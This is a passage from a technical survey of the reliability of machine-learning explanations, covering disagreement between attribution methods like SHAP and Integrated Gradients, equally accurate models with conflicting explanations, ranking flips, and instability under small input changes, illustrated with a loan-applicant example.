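The algebra is correct, but it applies only when all the methods estimate the same quantity $T$. Five runs of SHAP meet this condition, but Gradient × Input and SHAP do not, because they use different baselines. Averaging their scores for the refused applicant gives 24 for late payments, 32 for debt and −8 for income. These averages compare her with a baseline nobody would choose on purpose, an applicant halfway between the two methods' baselines who earns £20,000, owes £4,000 and has made 0.4 late payments.

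Later versions address practical difficulties. Methods produce scores on different scales, so *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) rescales each explanation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging. This makes the sizes comparable, but it can turn a small positive score negative. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages rankings and penalises features whose sign differs between methods, on the view that such features are unstable. That rule would penalise income in the weighted-sum model, even though income's effect there is stable. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights of the average to improve measures of robustness and faithfulness. This is more defensible because it states a goal, but measures of faithfulness can rank the same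 explanations differently, as Shanklin and colleagues' example showed.

Developers can also change the model to make the methods agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On Californian house prices, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ranked in the same order rose from 56 to 79 percent, although the penalty included neither method. On another dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It probably works by making the network closer to a weighted sum of its inputs. This trade-off may be reasonable for a lender building a new model, but retraining doesn't explain the old model's decisions, and Schwarzschild and colleagues say that more agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable.

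### What to report with an explanation

Since most of these differences come from choices that users never see, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes or relies on attribution scores:

1. The model, and which of its outputs the scores explain.
2. What counts as a feature, and any rescaling or smoothing of the scores for display.
3. The baseline or background data.
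4. The value function, or the way the method alters inputs.
5. The path between baseline and input, or how the method samples groups of features.
6. Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks, such as scores that add up to the output.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty.
8. The result of a check with randomised model weights or training labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
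10. The known failures that could affect this use.

Items 3 and 4 would show why Gradient × Input and SHAP disagreed about the applicant's income, and item 7 would show whether her main reason changes from run to run. An auditor could use the full list to reproduce the scores and see what she was compared with. But the lender still chooses the comparison, so two lenders with identical models could both complete the checklist honestly and give her different main reasons if one compared her with all its applicants and the other only with those it had accepted.

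## Equally accurate models with opposite explanations

A lender that retrains its model on the same data may get one that is just as accurate but gives different reasons for its decisions. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of a network's weights, and developers make further choices about data and settings. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the acceptable models together. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. For a family of models $\mathcal F$, it is

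$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(f)]\le \mathbb E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\epsilon\}$$

$L(f)$ is the prediction error of model $f$, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model such as the one now in use, and $\epsilon$ is the extra error the analyst will tolerate.

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling that feature's values across people, much as Datta and colleagues did, but they look at the model's error instead of its decisions. Model reliance is the error after scrambling divided by the normal error. A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the whole Rashomon set.

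Equally accurate models can have very different explanations. Suppose a lender uses applicants' stated income ($x_1$) and the income in their bank records ($x_2$) to predict how much they can afford to repay. Both incomes are measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.98. The true outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus random noise with a variance of 1.

| Model | Mean squared error | Reliance on stated income | Reliance on bank income |
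|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: $x_1+x_2$ | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Form-only: $2x_1$ | 1.04 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Bank-only: $2x_2$ | 1.04 | 1.0 | 8.6 |

If an applicant's stated income and bank income are both one standard deviation below average, all three models predict −2. SHAP attributes −1 to each feature for the balanced model, but all −2 to stated income for the form-only model and all −2 to bank income for the bank-only model. All three models are formulas anyone can read, so interpretable models have the same problem.

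The swap adds little error because the two features are strongly correlated. Moving an amount $d$ of weight from one feature to the other raises the error by $2d^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Moving all of it adds 0.04 here, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would add 1.00 and double the error.

Fisher and colleagues used this range to study COMPAS. Unlike ProPublica, whose linear model assumed a particular formula for COMPAS, they looked at a broad class of models that predict its scores fairly well and asked how much any of them could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them are probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. Computing the range for neural networks remained an open problem.

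### The same prediction with opposite signs

Model reliance describes a model's behaviour over a whole population. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, look at single predictions. They call two explanations contradictory if a feature has a positive score under one model and a negative score under another that is about as accurate. An applicant could be told that her age helped her, even though a similarly accurate model would have counted it against her.

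Brunet and colleagues trained 200 neural networks on the same synthetic data, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3 percent, whose accuracies ranged from 93.3 to 93.6 percent. At some inputs, these networks agreed closely on the probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. A lender therefore can't identify applicants with unreliable explanations just by checking where its models' predictions disagree. Brunet and colleagues also found contradictory explanations on three risk-assessment datasets.

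In linear models, the sign of a feature's weight can reverse if the best model's weight is close enough to zero that the range of weights among good models includes both signs. That range widens as the feature's correlation with another feature grows. It is also wider if the feature varies little between people, so even an uncorrelated feature can change sign if it is weak.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of a network. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the other two fixed. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the other sources, but those networks disagreed more in their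 predictions. On tabular data, their explanations also generally shared the fewest top features, even when the networks predicted the same class. The differences were smaller for images. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. Fixing the starting weights would make the explanation reproducible, but the choice of weights would still be arbitrary.

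### Why no ranking can fit every model

If good models disagree, perhaps a lender could publish one ranking of features that is right for all of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is impossible if two good models put the same pair of features in opposite orders. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
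- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. This concerns retraining, and has nothing to do with small changes to the input or with repeated runs of SHAP on one model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. SHAP's "completeness", which means that the scores add up to the output, is unrelated.

The proof is short. Suppose model $f$ scores $j$ above $k$ and model $f'$ scores $k$ above $j$, as the form-only and bank-only models do. A complete ranking must put either $j$ or $k$ first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But to be faithful to $f'$, it must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

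The proof is short because its premise is already close to the conclusion. To show that the premise often holds, the paper considers two features that are interchangeable in the data. Swapping these two inputs in any good model that scores one above the other gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. If the training method is random and treats the features alike, each ranking will come up half the time.

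Real features are rarely interchangeable. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between two features' scores over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the share of models with the less common order, called the flip rate, is

$$\text{flip rate}=\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below $z$. A gap of one standard deviation gives a flip rate of 16 percent, and no gap gives 50 percent. Caraker and colleagues compared this formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It did well for pairs with a gap above half a standard deviation. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicted an average flip rate of 40 percent, but the observed rate was 18 percent. They describe the ranking of correlated features as a coin flip, and this result suggests that it is usually less random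 than that, even for features with similar scores.

### How often rankings flip

Their clearest real example comes from breast cancer data with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 patients. Two measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their importance ranking had a flip rate of 48 percent across 50 boosted-tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of only 2 percent, so high correlation alone wasn't enough to make the ranking unstable.

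Part of this variation arose because each random seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. With both sets fixed, the share of pairs with a flip rate above 10 percent fell from 37 to 23 percent. Neural networks were less consistent, with 87 percent of pairs above that threshold. Noise in SHAP explains little of this, because when Caraker and colleagues kept one network and redrew only the background data, 11 percent of pairs exceeded the threshold.

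They then surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 boosted-tree models on each. In 52 of the datasets, or 68 percent, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 percent. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch many borderline pairs. A pair with a true flip rate of 10 percent has a 32 percent chance of being counted. Elsewhere they put the survey's power at about 60 percent, but their own table gives that figure for a true rate of 15 percent. A small sample can also produce false alarms. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of being counted, and one counted pair is enough to classify the whole dataset as unstable. With 50 independent pairs at that rate, the chance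 of at least one false alarm is 98 percent. The survey also counts flips between features at the bottom of the ranking, so it doesn't show that the *most important* feature changes in 68 percent of datasets, as the paper's introduction says.

In a lending example, Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP can rank income first in about half of retrained models and debt-to-income ratio first in the other half, so the reason given to a rejected applicant would depend on the random seed. The example illustrates the theorem well, but they only assert the even split, and their own tests found less instability. In their simulated credit data, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the flip rate was 8 percent. In real data from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs they found was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

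Reasons changed far more often in another simulation, which had five similar income features, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43 percent got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the explanation came from. A lender that records several similar measures of the same thing therefore has more reason to worry than a lender with a few distinct features.

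### How far one feature pulls ahead in boosted trees

Caraker and colleagues also tried to predict how unequal the scores would be within a single model. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on stated income, it captures much of the information that stated income shares with bank income, so later trees gain less from splitting on bank income. Under their assumptions, the leading feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, and the scores have the same ratio.

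They compared the formula with the splits in real boosted trees:

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but trees of depth 3 gave 1.30. At a correlation of 0.3, all four kinds of tree gave higher ratios than the formula predicts.

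The formula assumes that one split captures all the variation in a feature, but a split only divides people into two groups, which captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the variation in a Gaussian feature. Caraker and colleagues therefore replace $\rho^2$ with $\alpha\rho^2$ and fit $\alpha$ to the results. A value of 0.60 works fairly well for trees of depth 1. Trees of depth 3 need 0.30, probably because their lower splits use the other correlated features. The corrected formula doesn't fit trees of depth 10.

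Lean could not have caught this, because it checked only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and the split counts are among those assumptions. The impossibility proof doesn't use the split counts, so it is unaffected.

### Averaging over retrained models

Since no ranking can have all three properties, a lender has to give one up. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance:

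$$\bar\varphi_j=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

Here $\varphi_j(f_i)$ is the average absolute SHAP score of feature $j$ in model $f_i$. With enough models, interchangeable features have nearly equal averages, and the lender reports a tie. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

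Convergence can be much slower on real data. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 45 percent with one model, 45 percent with ten and 30 percent with 25. It reached zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in the pool, so every average of 50 was probably the same average. To bring the flip rate down to 5 percent, their own formula requires

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

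models. The gap for this pair is about 0.15 standard deviations, which gives 120.

Exact ties almost never occur in practice, so DASH needs a rule for when to call features tied. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error and declare a tie if the result is below 1.96. A tie may only mean the lender trained too few models to detect a small difference.

DASH leaves the order within tied groups unspecified and multiplies the computation needed for training. Its ranking also describes what models of the lender's kind tend to rely on, rather than the particular model the lender still uses to make decisions. The lender could avoid this mismatch by using the combined model for decisions too. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that the explanations of ensembles, which combine several models' predictions, agree with one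 another more than those of single models do.

### Keeping only what good models agree on

Averaging explanations across models can still rank one feature above another when the two should be tied. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ had exactly the same role, then explained an input where both had the same value. The average scores were 3.90 for $x_1$ and 4.65 for $x_2$, which suggests that $x_2$ matters more. Four of the five networks also ranked $x_2$ first, but the one that ranked $x_1$ first was the second most accurate.

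Laberge and colleagues keep only statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. They first discard any feature whose sign differs between good models. Among the rest, feature $i$ ranks below feature $j$ only if

$$|\phi_i(h,x)|\le|\phi_j(h,x)|\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)$$

where $\phi_i(h,x)$ is the score of feature $i$ when model $h$ assesses input $x$. The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. For the five networks, it puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ and doesn't compare them with each other. It leaves out $x_4$, which had no effect on the outcome.

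They applied this to house prices, allowing models an extra error of $200. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, good models predicted anything from $40,000 to $83,000, but in all of them its poor quality and small first floor were the most important reasons for the low estimate. The lack of a garage was left out of the explanation because it raised the estimate in some models and lowered it in others. Predictions can be consistent across all the good models and still be inaccurate. For another house, which sold for $466,000, every good model predicted $415,000 or less.

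This caution may leave a lot out of the explanation. For the applicant whose stated and bank incomes are both low, bank income scores zero in the form-only model, and stated income scores zero in the bank-only model. Neither feature has a consistent sign, so the explanation omits both. Yet their combined score is between about −1.8 and −2.2 for every model within 0.04 of the best. The lender would do better to report "income" as a single reason. Laberge and colleagues largely avoided this problem with the houses by removing strongly correlated features before training.

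The user also has to choose $\epsilon$. A wider tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer statements that hold for all of them. For linear and additive regression, the method can check every good model, because the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid and a formula gives the highest and lowest scores. The method also covers kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not neural networks, so the five-network example compares only the five that were trained.

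### Explaining the model that made the decision

The refused applicant might object that one model turned her down, and that she doesn't care about models the lender never used. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that a lender that picks one model fixes a single score for each person. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model's ranking is reproducible.

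The objection is right about past decisions. If the form-only model refused the applicant, her stated income was the whole reason. If she mistyped it, DASH would make the explanation worse, because giving equal weight to her bank records would make the mistake look less important than it was.

The objection also limits what Caraker and colleagues can conclude about audits. They describe a SHAP audit for discrimination as a coin flip when a proxy for race is correlated with an innocent feature of similar importance. But their argument is about audits of separately trained models. An auditor with access to the deployed model can test how each feature affects its predictions, though she can't assume the result will hold after the lender retrains it.

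Other questions depend on models that nobody deployed. An applicant may want to know whether her refusal was arbitrary, and she cannot learn from an explanation of one model that an equally accurate one would have accepted her. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how the final choice of model affects individuals. Models with nearly equal accuracy give scientists another reason not to treat an explanation of one model as a discovery about the world, as *But Are You Sure?* warns. More data of the same kind may not help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) shows that if incompatible explanations imply exactly the same observations, no number of those observations is enough to choose between them.

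The applicant also needs to think about other models if she plans to apply again, because the lender may have retrained by then. Suppose she needs a score of at least 0. Under the form-only model, raising her stated income to the average would be enough, but the bank-only model would still give her −2. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the smallest change that works for every model in an approximate Rashomon set. For linear models, the changed application $x'$ has to satisfy

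$$\hat\theta^{\top}x'-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x'^{\top}H^{-1}x'}\ \ge\ t$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the best model's weights, $t$ is the score she needs, and $H$ measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. The square root is the most that any model in the set could take off the best model's score. Here, the applicant would have to raise both measures of income to the average, which is more work than satisfying the form-only model but gives her a score of 0 under all three.

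This guarantee covers only the approximate set. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer, whereas a network retrained from new starting weights would differ in every layer. Even advice that worked for every model in the set could fail if the lender retrained on new data or raised the score it requires.

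## Explanations that change when the input barely changes

An applicant may get a different explanation after correcting a small mistake on her form, even if the lender never retrains its model. This is instability, the last of three problems that Lakkaraju and Bastani list. Slack and colleagues distinguish it from variation between repeated runs on the same input. Instability can remain even when a method computes its scores exactly.

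Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it with a ratio. They compare the explanation $\phi(x)$ of an input with the explanations of other inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$, and look for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

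The double bars stand for straight-line distance. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change, and this ratio, the local Lipschitz estimate, approximates that limit for the explanation near one input. Lower values mean more stability. For data made up of categories that can't change by a small amount, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case only with similar real cases. They think no single value is right for every purpose, so they use the ratio to compare methods.

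### A correct explanation that reverses

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default as

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

where $x$ is debt in units of £100,000. The sine term adds or subtracts at most one percentage point, so a graph of the model would look like a slightly rough straight line. But its slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between 11 and −9. One applicant has no debt, and another owes £314 ($x=0.00314$).

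| | No debt | £314 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gradient, in points per extra £1,000 | +11 | −9 |
| Actual effect of owing £1,000 more, in points | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The output rises by only 0.003 between the two applicants, while the gradient changes sign. Both gradients are correct, but only for changes of a few pounds. The first £10 of debt adds 0.11 points, which matches the gradient of 11 points per £1,000. Over a £1,000 change, the ripples mostly cancel out. At $x=0$ the local Lipschitz estimate for the gradient is about 7,200, whereas the model's output never changes by more than 11 times the change in $x$.

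The general cause is curvature, the rate at which slopes change. If $\delta$ is a small change to the input, then

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of the model's second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for everybody. In the sine example the second derivative reaches 10,000.

SHAP is much more stable here. With a single feature, its score is the output minus the average output, so it differs by only 0.003 between the two applicants. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a general limit. If a model's outputs for nearby inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them, the lists of SHAP scores differ by at most $2\sqrt d\,L$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of features. The theorem also covers models that meet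 the condition only with high probability. For 20 features, the limit is about $9L$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, it is $776L$, too loose to be useful.

### Jumps in tree models

Decision trees have no such $L$, because their outputs jump at thresholds. Between thresholds the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so people explain trees with methods such as SHAP and LIME. Those explanations can jump even where the output stays the same. Consider this tree:

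- If debt is £10,000 or less, the risk is 60 percent for applicants with a low income and 20 percent for the rest.
- If debt is above £10,000, the risk is 60 percent for applicants with a late payment and 20 percent for the rest.

Suppose that half the applicants in the background data have a debt above £10,000, half have a low income, half have a late payment, and the three are independent. The average risk is then 40 percent. An applicant with a low income and a late payment has a 60 percent risk on both sides of the threshold, and interventional SHAP divides the extra 20 points as follows:

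| Her debt | Score for income | Score for late payments | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| £10,001 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

A one-pound difference in debt changes the main reason given. The scores describe the tree correctly, since it checks a different feature on each side of the threshold. The local Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit here, because the explanation would change just as much if the two debts differed by a penny.

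A random forest averages many trees, which replaces a few large jumps in the prediction with many small ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on standard tabular datasets and searched the area around each of 200 test cases for the largest change in the LIME and SHAP scores. In the Boston housing data, they found extremely similar records with considerably different explanations.

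### Early experiments with images

Most experiments on instability have used image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels, a change that is hard to see. The network's labels stayed the same, and its confidence hardly changed. But on average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 pixels that an explanation scored highest were still in the top 1,000. This was true for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network.

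The figure is not as bad as it sounds. Images of this kind have around 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2 percent of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

The shape did change when they used optimisation to search for the most disruptive changes of the same size. In a photograph of a trailer truck, these changes moved the high scores from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the image correctly. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

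Influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring how much each training example contributed to it, can also give different results when the input barely changes. In a test with 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, deliberately chosen small changes to the input left only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. Random changes had much less effect, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the old and new scores.

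Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the number of inputs. A simple network might compute a weighted sum of its inputs and apply a nonlinear function to it. If all $d$ weights have the same size and their squares add up to 1, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction changes the sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For a large colour image, that is 388 times $\varepsilon$. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large change in the sum, moving it to a point where the function has a different slope. In this simple network, however, the new slope scales all the gradients by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels stays the same. The ranking can change only in a network with more layers. Extra layers also make it possible to change the explanation without changing the prediction, because the direction that changes the explanation fastest can be at right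 angles to the direction that changes the prediction fastest.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven explanation methods on handwritten digits and found all of them sensitive to small changes in the input. LIME was the most sensitive, and methods that only query the model were generally less stable than gradient methods. Part of that difference may be sampling noise, because dividing even a little noise by the tiny distance between two inputs gives a large ratio. Sampling noise can't explain their example with a plain gradient, though. A network gave a photograph of a dog a 0.7308 probability of being a bull mastiff and an almost identical photograph 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were strikingly different.

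Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone altering an image can choose its new explanation in advance. They used optimisation to alter a photograph until its explanation resembled that of a second photograph, and did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods. The classifications all stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by around 0.001. One altered photograph had a saliency map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

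These experiments measure two different risks. The results for deliberate changes apply when someone searches for a disruptive change to hide how a network reached its decision. An ordinary user is more likely to face something like Ghorbani and colleagues' random noise, which changes the rank of many individual pixels but leaves most of the picture recognisable.

### Measurements from 2026

Later image networks have the same problem. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks and 1,000 images. They rescaled every explanation to run from 0 to 1 and used a measure called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation among several small changes to the input. These are some of their results for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

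| Max-sensitivity (low is stable) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 |

A method such as Grad-CAM++ can be stable on one network and very unstable on another. The figures are rough because Nishankar and colleagues tried only three changes per image with a single random seed, and because a few extreme images raise some averages, including the 17.18.

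Stability also revealed little about faithfulness in the ViT-B/16 results. Attention rollout, which traces how the network passes information between parts of an image, was the most stable method. But its maps were nearly flat, and it ranked last of the 13 methods on a test that compares each map's scores with the effects of deleting pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, was the second most stable and ranked first on the same test. This ranking is only suggestive, because the deletion test did not separate the methods reliably across networks.

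Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report much larger differences in stability. Their method, ERIG, moves in steps from a black image to the real one and shares out the change in the network's output at each step. Pixel $i$ gets the share

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient at that step. The number $\tau$ controls how far the shares may differ. With a very large $\tau$, every pixel gets the same share, and the explanation is perfectly stable and useless. Myana and colleagues found that a value of about 3 worked well.

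They tried 50 random changes on each of 100 images. For ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, the results include:

| | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.07 |

Lower values are better in every column. By the first two measures, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients. But both measures depend on the size of the scores, so a method could improve a thousandfold just by dividing all its scores by 1,000. Relative input stability avoids this by comparing percentage changes. A value of 30 means that a 1 percent change in the image can change the explanation by about 30 percent. By this measure, ERIG is still 28 times as stable as Integrated Gradients, but SmoothGrad drops from second place to last.

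On average, ERIG scored only 0.44 percent better on faithfulness tests than the strongest competing method. Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Averaging and smoothing

SmoothGrad tries to remove instability by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. For the sine model, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives an average slope of

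$$1+10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$$

| Standard deviation of the noise | Slope with no debt | Slope with £314 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | −9 |
| 0.001 (£100) | 7.07 | −5.07 |
| 0.002 (£200) | 2.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.005 (£500) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With enough noise, both applicants get a slope of 1, or one point per extra £1,000. Unlike the plain gradient, this is the slope of a blurred model, whose output is the average over debts within several hundred pounds. The blurred slope is a better guide for an applicant considering borrowing another £1,000, since the true effects are 0.5 and 1.5 points. It is less useful to a developer checking the model for ripples, because the averaging removes them. ROPE, which fits explanations to shifted data, involves a similar trade-off.

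These figures assume an unlimited number of noise samples. With 50 samples, a common choice, each average slope would typically be off by about 1, which is as large as the slope itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, have a bounded Lipschitz constant. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by the noise level $\sigma$, and it doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In practice the benefit is moderate, with SmoothGrad between two and four times as stable as the plain gradient on all eight of Nishankar and colleagues' networks.

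Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead of the input. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and a network with many such kinks has a gradient that jumps in many places. When they compute an explanation, they replace ReLU with a rounded version:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$$

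With $\beta=1$, the slope rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 as $x$ goes from −0.01 to 0.01. For two inputs with the same output, the direction of the gradient provably changes by at most a constant times $\beta$ times the distance between them, measured along the surface where the output stays the same. A path along that surface can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two images can look alike and still have very different explanations.

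Smoothing the network recovered the original explanations of the manipulated images and made the explanations much harder to manipulate, even for someone who knew about the smoothing. It needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. But the resulting explanation describes the smoothed network, not the original network that made the decision.

Developers can avoid this mismatch by training a more stable network and using it for the decisions too. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a training term that rewards consistent explanations when an image is transformed, such as by flipping it. For ViT-B/16, a stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60 to 93.32 percent. The explanations also did better on a deletion test, so the gain didn't come from making them more uniform. However, flips are large changes, so this result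 is little evidence of stability under small noise.

### Certified stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) provide certificates, which are mathematical guarantees about particular explanations. The stability they certify is different from the kind the Lipschitz estimate measures. They keep the input fixed, take the highest-scoring quarter of its features as the explanation, and hide the rest. Then they check whether the prediction stays the same when they reveal a few more features. In one example, a network recognised a sea turtle from the patches LIME had selected, but predicted a coral reef when three more patches were visible.

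The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that the prediction survives when someone reveals up to $r$ extra features, with every possible selection equally likely. To estimate it, Jin and colleagues draw random selections and count how often the prediction stays the same. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of draws is

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

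Estimating the share of selections that would change the prediction to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes 738 draws, whatever the model or the number of features. If no draw changes the prediction, 59 draws are enough to conclude with the same confidence that at most 5 percent of selections would change it.

Such a guarantee can miss a consistent weakness. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches, of which the explanation uses 49. Suppose adding one particular patch from the other 147 always flips the prediction. Only about 2 percent of the selections of up to three patches include it, so the explanation could still have a 98 percent stability rate.

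An earlier method gave a stronger guarantee, that no selection of extra features up to a certain number would change the prediction. It averaged the model's predictions over copies of the input with random features hidden. If each feature stays visible with probability $\lambda$, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ extra features. Even at $\lambda=0.25$, which hides three-quarters of the features and noticeably lowers accuracy, it covers only two.

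Jin and colleagues' method doesn't need this averaging, but they found that a mild version ($\lambda$ of 0.5 or more) often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They also proved that averaging multiplies the gap between a lower limit on the stability rate and 100 percent by $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$, a lower limit of 80 percent would become 90 percent.

On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods. On text, the differences between methods were less clear. None of these rates measures whether a slightly different image would get the same explanation.

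### Whether to blame the method or the model

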